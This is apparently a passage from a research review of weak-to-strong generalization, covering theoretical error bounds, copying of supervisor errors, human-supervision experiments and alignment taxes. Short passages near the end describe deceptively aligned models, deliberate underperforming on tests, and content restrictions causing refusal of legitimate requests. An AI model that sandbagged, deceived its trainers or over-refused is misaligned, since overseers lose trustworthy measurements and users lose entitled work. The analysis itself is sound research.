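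Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add a limit from the other side. For classification, they prove that

$$E_w - c\sqrt{D} \;\le\; E_s \;\le\; E_w + c\sqrt{D}$$

where E_w and E_s are the errors of the supervisor and student, D is their disagreement and c is a constant. A student that disagrees with its supervisor only slightly can be only slightly better. But naive fine-tuning works by reducing D, so the training objective itself limits the improvement. This fits the OpenAI finding that the confidence loss helped by making students agree with their supervisors less.

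The other limit is the supervisor's own error. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to recognise harmless replies, and found that a given student did better with a larger supervisor. The bounds contain an unspecified constant, so they can't give a compute factor.

### A floor that depends on the supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger limit. Its main example is a random feature network, which has a random, fixed first layer and a second layer that is trained. The weak supervisor is a narrow network and the strong student is a wide one, so the student's only advantage is size. The student can still beat its supervisor if training stops early, before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

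The student's error is at least of the order of the supervisor's error squared, however wide the student is. An error of 1 is what a model would get by always answering zero. If the supervisor's error is 0.2, the student's error can fall only to about 0.04. Medvedev and colleagues prove limits of this kind for a much broader class of models, including students with pretrained features. A supervisor that is barely better than chance can't produce a student with a small error, and the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does too.

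How much this floor matters depends on how steep the ground-truth curve is. If b is 0.5, reducing error fivefold, from 0.2 to 0.04, takes 25 times the supervisor's compute, and any student compute beyond that is wasted. If b is 0.1, the same reduction takes about 10 million times the supervisor's compute, which is the entire gap in OpenAI's widest experiment. On a curve that shallow, the floor might never have shown up in the data.

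PGR also hides this floor. It is 0.99 when the supervisor's error is 1%, the student's is 0.01% and the ceiling's is zero, and it gets closer to 1 as the supervisor improves. Medvedev and colleagues consider PGR too coarse a measure for this reason.

Together, the squared-error floor and the power law imply a minimum rate at which supervisors have to improve. Suppose the supervisor's compute grows as $C^s$ when the student's grows as C. The supervisor's error then falls as $C^{-bs}$, so the floor falls as $C^{-2bs}$, while the ceiling's error falls as $C^{-b}$. If s is below ½, the ceiling's error eventually drops below the floor, and the shortfall grows from there. The supervisor therefore needs at least half an OOM of extra compute for each OOM the student gains. Even then, the shortfall could grow for reasons other than the floor.

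Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that a student can reach the floor in some cases. Their supervisor is a random feature network with the best possible weights for its width, and their student is infinitely wide. During training, one part of the student's error falls as it learns the task, and another rises as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If the correct answer is a function of a single degree of complexity, such as a purely linear one, stopping at the right moment makes the student's error scale as the square of the supervisor's. If training never stops, the student's error ends up equal to the supervisor's.

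These formulas also describe how a correctly supervised network improves with width, so they can be used to convert the student's error into an equivalent width, though Oliveira and Paquette don't do this. For a linear function of 100 inputs and a supervisor with 1,000 units, the supervisor's error is about 100/1,000, or 0.1, ignoring constants, and the best student's is about 0.01. A correctly supervised network would need 10,000 units to match that student. The student has infinitely many, so its shortfall in width is infinite. Making the student wider doesn't help, but making the supervisor ten times wider raises the student's equivalent width a hundredfold.

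That is close to a best case. When the correct answer mixes simple and complex parts, the parts may need different stopping times, and the student may not reach the squared error. The results for this type of network also depend on the formulas describing the real networks accurately. Oliveira and Paquette haven't proved this assumption, but their simulations match the formulas closely.

### Do weak labels change the exponent?

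The shortfall can grow because of a floor or because of a smaller exponent. For the exponent, *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison that the conversion needs, between a model trained on another model's labels and the same model trained on correct ones. The models are linear and have more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights.

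Correct labels are usually not the best ones in this setting. The preference for small weights distorts what the model learns, and labels that exaggerate the strongest features and play down the weakest can partly cancel the distortion. Even a weak supervisor, meaning one that ignores the weakest features, can provide better training labels than the correct ones. This advantage disappears once there are more examples than weights.

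But the exponent stays the same. Ildiz and colleagues assume that the features become steadily less important, with the i-th feature contributing $i^{-\beta}$ to the answer. Unless β is very large, the error with n labels falls as $n^{-(\beta-1)}$, whether the labels are correct or are the best weak labels that any supervisor could give. In an example they plot, β is 1.5, so the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in both cases. Weak labels can therefore lower K′, even below K, but can't make b′ larger than b. In the most favourable case, the shortfall is a constant factor below 1x, which means that weak labels save resources.

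Real supervisors are unlikely to be so well designed. Ildiz and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on labels from three much smaller image networks. ResNet-50 beat all three supervisors but did worse than when trained on correct labels, as GPT-4 had. They attribute this to the small networks not selecting features in the way their theory requires. The theorem does not rule out that such a supervisor also gives the student a smaller exponent.

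Here too, the exponent is for the number of labels, n. If a developer made the model larger in proportion to the data, compute would grow as the square of n, and an exponent of 0.5 in data would become 0.25 in compute. Exponents that are equal in data would also be equal in compute, but 10% more error would correspond to about 1.5x less compute, compared with 1.2x less data. Even this conversion is loose, because the labels in the theorem correspond to fine-tuning data, while nearly all of a large model's compute goes into pretraining, which the theorem leaves out.

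Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student's exponent can be better than its supervisor's, which seems at first to contradict the previous result. They use random feature networks with a penalty on large weights, and they measure scale by the number of correct labels the supervisor learns from. The student's width, penalty and number of weak labels all grow as powers of that number.

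Whether the exponent improves depends on where the supervisor's error comes from. If the error comes mainly from noise in the supervisor's training data, which happens when the penalty is too small, a student with the right width and penalty can always improve the exponent by filtering out the noise. In an extreme case, the supervisor gets no better with more data, but its student improves at the best possible rate. If the error comes mainly from missing part of the pattern, the student can improve the exponent only if it is wider than the supervisor and the correct answer is a fairly smooth function of the input. In this case, the exponent can improve even when the supervisor's training labels contain no noise.

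Wu and colleagues show that a student can make up for a badly tuned supervisor, but if the supervisor already has the best width and penalty, no student can improve on its exponent. The best exponent any student can reach equals the best one for a model trained on correct labels. The two papers therefore agree that in the long run the shortfall is at best a constant factor. Reaching that outcome requires a supervisor that keeps getting more correct labels.

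I think this is weak evidence about large language models, because we can't tell from the theorem whether a small pretrained supervisor's errors resemble noise or missed patterns.

### More weak labels can hurt

Weak labels are cheap, so a developer with a larger student might also collect more of them, but this can backfire in the linear setting. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that have the same capacity and are trained the same way, without early stopping or a penalty on weights. The student beats its supervisor only with an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few it can't learn the task, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise. There may be two separate ranges that work, depending on the noise and on how quickly the features fade in importance.

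In Ildiz and colleagues' model, too, a student with unlimited weak labels becomes identical to its supervisor. Its equivalent compute would then fall to the supervisor's, and the shortfall would be the full difference between the student's compute and the supervisor's.

When the student instead has more features than its supervisor, Zeinalpour and Najafi find that the scarcer of weak labels and student width determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. If labels are scarcer, the student beats its supervisor only within a limited range of label counts, as before. If width is scarcer, the student beats its supervisor only once its width passes a threshold, after which more labels help. Scaling up only labels or only width can therefore change which one is scarcer, so a trend from small experiments may reverse.

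Zeinalpour and Najafi cite one sign that this happens outside linear models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a large study of language models trained on other models' outputs, found that adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over a weaker teacher, even when the student had much more capacity.

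## Whether the result carries over to people supervising superhuman models

In OpenAI's experiment and most of the work that followed, the supervisor was a smaller model. In the case that matters for alignment, the supervisor would be a person, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about that case. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. The second, pretraining leakage, is that today's models have read plenty of human-level work on the kinds of task they are tested on, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to read.

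### How easily the student can copy

A student model can fit weak labels by doing the task or by predicting its supervisor's answers. The second approach fits the labels better because it also reproduces the supervisor's mistakes.

In OpenAI's experiment, larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did on language questions that it got wrong. This was surprising because the larger students had more capacity to learn the supervisor's errors, and all the students were trained to match the same labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

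That protection may not extend to human errors. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 forum post that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn most of the typos, and so learns a mostly corrected version of the book. The post argues that a strong enough student will eventually learn the typos too. It may have to be much stronger than its teacher first, just as a computer needs far more power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. The post adds that copying would be easier if the student's pretraining data included the teacher's own output, which is already the case for human teachers.

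To see what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into the prompt. After each question they added a sentence in which someone gives the supervisor's answer and asks what the model thinks, so the student could match its supervisor by repeating the answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. For a gap of 7 OOMs and a straight curve, those averages convert as follows:

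| Method | PGR | Equivalent compute, relative to the supervisor | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.2 | 25x | 5.6 OOMs (400,000x) |
| Naive, label in prompt | 0.002 | 1.03x | 7.0 OOMs (9.7 million x) |
| Confidence loss | 0.8 | 400,000x | 1.4 OOMs (25x) |
| Confidence loss, label in prompt | 0.046 | 2.1x | 6.7 OOMs (4.8 million x) |

When the prompt includes the supervisor's label, the student performs about as well as a model of its supervisor's size and recovers almost none of the performance gap. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average performance gap recovered (PGR) has an uncertainty of 0.108 and could easily be zero.

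This is a worst case, because a real student would have to predict its supervisor's answer, and even a model trained on most of the internet can't predict one person's label perfectly. A more realistic test would mix a small model's writing into a larger model's pretraining data and then use the small model to supervise the larger one.

### Labels with the same accuracy and different errors

How much a student copies also depends on which mistakes its supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers trained on a mid-sized model's internal features for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on it. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with equally accurate ones that had random errors, the student became much more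 accurate than its labels.

They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student roughly matched the accuracy that supervisor had before the noise was added, because it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to a developer, if one makes careless slips and the other repeats the same misconception.

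The pattern of errors also mattered when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. They started from correct labels and flipped as many as the weak supervisor had got wrong. Depending on the version, they flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where the ceiling model was least sure or most confidently right. PGR varied greatly between versions, although every set of labels was equally accurate. Students learned to copy the errors on long questions much sooner than those of a real small model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

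The 10x to 300x shortfall for OpenAI's headline result is therefore specific to the mistakes that small language models make. Human mistakes could give a smaller or a much larger figure. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) expect the errors of hurried people, like those of small models, to be mostly systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning or social bias. A student model is more likely to keep systematic errors.

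Removing wrong labels only partly solves the problem, even for a supervisor who can identify them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that filtering can leave a poorer set of questions and so make the student generalise badly to hard ones. Its method improves both the labels and the questions, and recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models on maths problems. Human supervisors would probably face the same trade-off, since the labels they get right will mostly be on easier questions.

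### Whether models' errors are becoming more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far a supervisor and a student make the same mistakes before training. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

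c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. If two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version also accounts for the models' probabilities and for different wrong answers to the same question.

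Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, students gained more from supervisors whose errors differed from their own. The correlation between the similarity of their errors and the gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that larger students copy fewer errors, because it compares models of similar ability rather than a strong student with a weak supervisor. The overlap is more worrying for bootstrapping, where each model teaches one only slightly stronger, because any mistakes that neighbouring models share would go uncorrected.

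Whether the result carries over to human supervisors depends on whether models' mistakes are becoming more like ours. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers that found an early trend toward human-like mistakes in models trained on more data. If language models follow this trend, a human supervisor will have less to correct in a student that already makes the same mistakes.

The study also casts doubt on treating the strong ceiling as an upper limit. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5%, and the same strong models trained on correct labels 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 46%. But the supervisors correctly answered some questions that the models trained on correct labels got wrong. A student that was right whenever either of them was right would score 89.2%, and measured against that, PGR is 33%. The students seem to have learned some of these answers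 from their supervisors, since they got 42% of the questions right where only the supervisor had been right. Some of that could be ordinary variation between training runs, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right. A person may know even more that a model doesn't, so the top of the ground-truth curve isn't necessarily the best that human supervision could achieve.

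### Answers the student has already read

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that questions like those in SciQ, one of their language tasks, appear in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data. If so, the weak labels only have to draw out what the student already learned in pretraining. A superhuman model might instead learn its most important abilities through reinforcement learning, without seeing examples of people using them. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to draw out.

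The forum post concludes that the method's performance should peak near the best performance in the pretraining data, which in many fields means the best human performance. It allows that a model's architecture might let it do somewhat better.

This problem also affects methods with no supervisor. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that techniques such as ICM, in which a model labels its own training data, are semi-supervised if pretraining is included, because the pretrained model determines which answers look consistent. ICM's labels worked about as well as correct ones on common misconceptions and school maths, and part of the reason may therefore be that the model had read so much human writing on those subjects.

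Still, exposure can't explain everything. The chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all between players rated 1800 or higher, well above beginner level, yet chess gave some of OpenAI's worst results.

The image experiment with AlexNet was partly a response to this worry. Its students had learned from unlabeled photographs, so they had never seen an image classified, and nobody could have prompted them for the answer. They still beat their supervisor, which shows that a student can do so without having seen worked answers to the task.

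The AlexNet result doesn't show that weak supervision can draw out superhuman knowledge, because the photographs show things that people can name, and people supplied the correct labels. Training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen students may also have limited how many of AlexNet's errors they could copy. Exposure and copying errors are separate problems, and a superhuman model could have both.

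### Experiments with real people

Burns and colleagues suggest checking their analogy by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. Studies with human supervisors have been less ambitious.

Ye and colleagues recruited online workers to answer 1,000 everyday instructions, with one or two minutes for each, and trained Llama 3 70B on those answers. They then split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the instructions in the other half. Workers compared the models' answers with the originals, and the team substituted the model answers they preferred, replacing at most a tenth of the training set in each round. In both rounds, for more than 20% of the instructions, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. One worker had described a random forest, a machine-learning method, as a forest missing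 from maps, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

A student can therefore outdo hurried people at least sometimes. But the workers lacked time rather than ability, and Ye and colleagues warn that the two limits may produce different errors. The results most resembled their simulations with unreliable answers and reliable comparisons, so the workers could apparently still tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues expect people to lose that ability when models become superhuman.

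Wen, Ankner and colleagues came closer to supervising a superhuman model with the author-gender task, at which models far outperform people. Five people labelled 48 training examples, and the model failed to show its full ability when given these labels in its prompt. However, only 53.8% of the labels were right, so they contained almost no information about the task, and the result is little evidence of what would happen with a supervisor who is right 70% or 80% of the time.

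The same team compared human labels with ICM's on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Llama 3 70B did substantially worse with labels from single crowd workers than with its own. But the team graded both against the majority vote of four people, so the comparison measured how well one person predicts a group. It gives no evidence about judgements that no one in the group could make.

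None of these studies includes a set of smaller models trained on correct labels, so none gives an equivalent model for a human-supervised student.

### Where the conversion breaks down

A person has no pretraining compute, so the gap between a human supervisor and a student can't be stated in OOMs. This rules out the shortcut formula, (1 − PGR) × G, which requires the size of the gap, but one can still read the shortfall off the ground-truth curve without a compute figure for the supervisor.

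To use the shortcut, one could match a person to the correctly supervised model with the same score, but the matching model would differ for every task. A fairly small model might match people at identifying an author's gender, while on other tasks people still beat the largest models. Burns and colleagues note that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. They also had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, as a rough substitute for human judgement. Its rankings agreed reasonably well with human ratings and small models' confidence on reasoning tasks such as maths, but not on some language tasks.

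The lack of correct labels is much more serious. The conversion needs them to train the models on the ground-truth curve and to score those models and the student. Without them, a developer can't build the curve or place the student on it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues could let AI agents improve PGR for days only because a program could grade every attempt. A developer with a superhuman model might be unable to tell whether its shortfall on the tasks it cares about most is 2x or 2 million x.

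### Substitutes for correct labels

Some questions, such as forecasting questions, are too hard for people when they label the data, but the answers can be checked later. Experimenters could collect people's predictions, train a student on them, wait for the events, and then use the outcomes to train smaller models and draw the curve. All the models would have to be pretrained before the events, or their pretraining data might contain the answers. The drawback is the delay, which grows with the importance of the question. For example, experimenters would have to wait twenty years to check whether a plan is safe over that period, which is too late to be useful.

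Using existing records avoids the delay. In the gender task, the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's ability to guess them. The task is therefore one of the few in this literature where a ground-truth curve could extend well above human performance, although guessing a blogger's gender has little to do with alignment.

Formal proof works for part of mathematics and for programs with a precise specification. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could follow, but not that the specification matches what the user wanted. That is one of the judgements Burns and colleagues fear people will be unable to make. Relying on formal proof also leaves gaps in the data, because a statement without a proof may still be true. If experimenters kept only statements someone had proved or disproved, the curve would describe the easier part of the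 subject.

The most practical substitute is probably to have novices supervise a model on tasks that experts can grade. Alignment researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the novices' and the experts'. Suppose law students label contracts, lawyers supply the correct answers, and a model trained on the students' labels scores 80%. If a model from the same family with a thirtieth of the compute also scores 80% when trained on the lawyers' labels, then using the students' labels is equivalent to a 30-fold loss of compute. This measurement would include the effect of real human errors, but it couldn't go beyond expert level, and the model would have read plenty of expert writing in pretraining.

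If a stronger AI model served as the expert, a curve drawn from its judgements could put the models in the wrong order. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

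Experimenters could also measure the shortfall on questions whose answers people can still check, then extrapolate to questions whose answers they can't. Burns and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their experiments point to one possible source of error. Models trained on only the easier language questions usually did worse than models trained on questions of every difficulty, even with correct labels and equally large training sets. If people can supply correct labels only for easy questions, the measured ceiling will be too low, and so will the measured shortfall.

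### The assumption of a 4-OOM gap

Burns and colleagues plan to align the first model that can automate alignment research, and then have that model help align its successors. They assume this first model will be only moderately superhuman, so weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of at most about 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. They give this number as an example and say they don't consider their assumptions valid by default.

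If the assumption holds, it limits the possible loss. A student that merely matches its supervisor would have a shortfall of 10,000x, which is still disastrous but smaller than the 10,000,000x possible in OpenAI's widest experiment. With a PGR of 0.2 and a straight curve, the shortfall would be about 1,600x.

The figure depends on which point on the compute scale counts as human level, and that point differs by task. Models also improve unevenly. Llama 3 70B is 20 points better than people at guessing an author's gender but nowhere near able to automate alignment research. By the time a model can do that research, it may be far more than 4 OOMs beyond people at some of the skills involved, and people would find those skills the hardest to supervise.

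The plan also depends on Burns and colleagues' assumption that moderately superhuman models will exist for long enough to finish the alignment work. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, models would go from human level to four orders of magnitude above it in four years. If AI systems sped up AI research, this could take much less time.

Bootstrapping would help if the steps could be small. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct and uses those predictions to filter the labels. Students trained this way matched or sometimes beat students trained on correct labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, which would mean a shortfall of 1x or less. A chain of such steps did better than one direct step as the students grew. But the filter reads the supervisor's internal activations, and nothing comparable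 is available for a person, so the step from people to the first model in the chain would need another method.

Burns and colleagues also assume that pretrained models won't be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. They reason that a model trained only to predict text may be highly intelligent without having long-term goals. The assumption is especially important for the confidence loss, which trains the student to favor its own answers over its supervisor's and would therefore reinforce any answers the student gave strategically.

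Deception would also distort the measurement, because a model that deliberately underperformed on a test would score lower even when trained on correct labels. If the largest models did this, the top of the ground-truth curve would be too low, and a weakly supervised student could appear to match one trained on correct labels while much of its ability remained hidden.

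## What the compute shortfall says about the size of an alignment tax

The main result of the 2023 experiment was a shortfall of roughly 10x to 300x in training compute. Whether this shortfall measures the alignment tax depends on what the developer could have had without accepting it, and on which kind of tax is meant. Leike (2022) separated several kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a year before he and his colleagues published the OpenAI paper.

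### Three taxes

A performance tax is the ability a model loses by being aligned. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release.

Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that developing it cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so a model ten times larger would have taken similar effort. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI could later do it in three by reusing code and data. Leike doubts that such savings will continue, because he expects the same techniques to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

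Training on weak labels takes no longer than training on correct ones and costs about the same, so if the compute shortfall is an alignment tax, it is a performance tax.

### Buying the performance back

Researchers have usually measured performance taxes as lost points on benchmarks. Leike prefers to measure them as the extra compute the aligned model needs at inference time, when it is answering questions, to match the unaligned model. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

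In best-of-2, the model answers each question twice and someone keeps the better answer. A model that always needs this uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He puts the tax at 40%, but a commenter pointed out that it should be 30%. The model uses four units of compute on a tenth of the tasks and one unit on the rest, which averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 units. If a share q of tasks needs best-of-n, the formula is

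$$\text{tax} = q\,(n-1)$$

Measuring the tax in inference compute assumes that someone can recognise the better answer. Suppose the aligned model solves 70% of problems, the unaligned one solves 91%, and repeated attempts are independent. Two attempts by the aligned model include at least one correct answer 91% of the time, so with a perfect judge, doubling the compute restores the lost performance, a tax of 100%. With a judge who picks at random, the score stays at 70% however many attempts the model makes. Under weak supervision the judge is unreliable, so more inference compute may not recover the performance lost to weak labels. On a yes-or-no question, choosing between the two possible answers is the same task as answering the question.

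A developer pays for training compute once per model and for inference compute with every answer. A training shortfall also raises running costs, because the developer runs a large model but gets the answers of a smaller one. Suppose training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, as EleutherAI assumed for the GPT-4 family, and the cost of an answer grows in proportion to the parameter count. With a shortfall of 25x, the equivalent model is five times smaller and five times cheaper to run. For shortfalls of 10x and 300x, the factors are about 3 and 17. These factors show how much a rival could save by getting the same answers from a smaller model. They differ from Leike's tax, which compares models of the same size.

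Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safety restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and saw wider adoption, though he notes that the products differed in other ways.

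Leike would accept a tax of 10x or even 100x for AI systems that do alignment research, since these systems don't have to win customers. Suppose the research needed for each new generation of models would cost 1% of that generation's development budget without any tax. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, bringing the research to 11% of the budget. This works only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next, because otherwise the taxes compound. It also assumes that more compute gets the work done. If the research needs a GPT-4-level researcher and weak labels produce a GPT-3.5-level one, running more copies may not help.

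### Taking the shortfall as the tax

One reason to equate the compute shortfall with an alignment tax is that the Alignment Forum entry defines the tax to include both extra compute and lost performance, and the shortfall expresses lost performance as an amount of compute. Another is that Burns and colleagues want weak labels to draw out abilities a strong model already has, without having to teach it anything new. The shortfall therefore measures ability that the developer has already spent compute on in pretraining but that the student fails to show.

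Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on pretraining. The careful one fine-tunes its model on people's unreliable judgements and has a compute shortfall of 25x, so its model is only as good as one from a $4 million run fine-tuned on correct labels. Its rival trains on sales figures, gets the model's full ability and wins most of the customers.

Even in this example, the careful company would need the catch-up compute to compete, and that can be far larger than 25x or even infinite. The example also assumes that sales figures work as well as correct labels. This is doubtful because sales figures are a poor guide to whether a contract is sound or a proof is valid, and a model trained on them might only become more persuasive.

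### Where correct labels exist

The shortfall could also greatly overestimate the tax. Developers can get correct labels for many valuable tasks by running a program against tests, checking a formal proof, or seeing who won a game. They would use weak labels only for the remaining tasks, so the shortfall would affect only part of what the model does.

Methods have also improved. Assuming a straight curve, the confidence loss alone reduced GPT-4's shortfall from 180,000x to 25x. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents recovered 97% of a much smaller gap on a chat task for about $18,000. In Leike's terms, such research replaces a performance tax with a development tax. This is usually worthwhile because a developer pays for the research once and can use the method on every later model.

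But tasks with correct labels don't need weak supervision, and most of the tasks that matter for alignment do. For example, Burns and colleagues would like to elicit a superhuman model's judgement of whether a piece of code contains a backdoor. A program that passes its tests could still have one, because the tests only check its output for the inputs someone thought to try.

The evidence of improvement is also weakest where improvement would matter most. Reward modelling, the OpenAI task closest to current alignment work, still had a shortfall in the thousands with the best method that didn't require correct answers. One of the agents' methods then gave no measurable improvement on a large commercial model. The overestimate is therefore probably large for a product as a whole, but small or nonexistent for judgements about safety.

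### Accuracy and robustness

The shortfall may also be too low. Burns and colleagues warn that their analogy with human supervisors may be too favourable. They also measure accuracy on ordinary test questions, and a reward model has to do more than answer those. An assistant trained against a reward model will in effect search for answers that the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

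An invented example shows how different these requirements are. Suppose one in every 1,000 of an assistant's answers is bad, but the reward model scores the bad ones above all the good ones. A single answer chosen at random is bad 0.1% of the time. If the assistant generates 1,000 answers and gives the one with the highest score, that answer is bad 63% of the time, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

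Two reward models with the same accuracy could therefore produce very different assistants. A weakly supervised GPT-4 and a smaller, correctly supervised model may perform equally well on a test set but differ once training starts to exploit their errors. Burns and colleagues assume in their alignment plan that either the concepts they draw out will be robust enough or a small amount of optimisation will be sufficient.

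The second possibility is a reasonable reply. Burns and colleagues suggest that people could use a model as an "oracle", asking for its judgement on particular questions without training another system against it. In the invented example, choosing the best of ten answers gives a bad one only 1% of the time. Models trained on correct labels also have exploitable errors, so exploitation increases the compute shortfall only if weak labels leave more or worse errors than correct labels do. This seems likely when the supervisor's errors are systematic, but there are no measurements of how large the effect is.

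### A rival with the same labels

The remaining possibility is that the shortfall isn't a tax at all, because a careless rival may have nothing better than the same weak labels. On this view the tax is a difference between two shortfalls:

$$\text{tax in OOMs} = \text{careful developer's shortfall} - \text{careless developer's shortfall}$$

If a careful developer and a careless one both train on the same weak labels and lose 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, the alignment tax is zero. If the careless developer instead trains on a measurable outcome and loses only 0.4 OOMs, the tax is one OOM, or 10x. If that outcome is a worse guide than people's judgement and the careless developer loses 2 OOMs, the careful developer is ahead by 0.6 OOMs.

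There is a second reason not to count the shortfall from a poor reward model as a performance tax. A performance tax is capability that a developer gives up in return for alignment. A developer with a poor reward model gives up no capability, because the pretrained model keeps all its abilities, but gets no alignment either. Its assistant may write excellent code that does something the user never wanted, which is a safety failure.

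Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a definition that helps to separate the two. Young argues that the term had no mathematical definition, and builds one on the assumption that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activations. Let v be the direction in which activations move as the model becomes safer, and c the direction in which they move as it gets better at some task. If α is the angle between them, the tax rate for that task is

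$$\tau = \cos^2 \alpha$$

At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and training can make the model safer without affecting its performance on the task. At 120 degrees, where safety and the task partly conflict, the rate is 0.25. Training can still achieve √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the greatest possible safety gain with no loss of capability.

This definition assumes that the safety direction is known. With weak labels, the developer has only a rough idea of it, and pushing the model in a slightly wrong direction makes it less safe than intended. The compute shortfall can therefore be large even when the tax rate is zero.

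This reading fits the standard definition best, but it doesn't establish that the tax is zero. A careful developer that can't tell whether its system is safe may hold it back, or restrict it to work that people can check, while a careless rival would sell it anyway. The income the careful developer loses is a cost of caution, and it results from weak supervision. Measuring this cost requires knowing how much of the system's use depends on judgements that people can't check, which no experiment with weak and strong models can measure.

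### Taxes below zero

Alignment work can also make a model more capable. Leike reports that human evaluators significantly preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. The larger model has 135 times as many parameters, so if both saw the same amount of text, it took about 135 times as much compute to pretrain. By this measure, the alignment training gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 135x, which is about as large as the loss in OpenAI's headline result.

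Whether the tax is positive or negative depends on the test. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks for question answering and translation. OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training. Leike notes that the preference results don't account for content restrictions, which may make a model refuse legitimate requests.

Some alignment researchers conclude that the best case is a negative tax, where a technique makes models both safer and more useful. Developers will adopt such a technique out of self-interest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example, since every leading developer uses some form of it.

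One objection is that usefulness and alignment partly overlap here, since a model that ignores its instructions scores badly on both. The sign of the tax also depends on the baseline. InstructGPT has a negative tax compared with GPT-3, but a version trained only to be helpful, without discouraging harmful answers, might have been more useful still. If so, InstructGPT's tax would be positive compared with that version. Finally, a technique that improves today's models doesn't necessarily make safe superhuman systems easier to build than unsafe ones.

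In Young's geometry, the tax can be negative when an improvement in capability points partly in the direction of safety. The tax rate is a square, so it does not show this sign. It equals 1 both when safety and capability point in exactly opposite directions and when they point in the same direction. The rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked, and only the angle between them shows whether improving one harms or helps the other.

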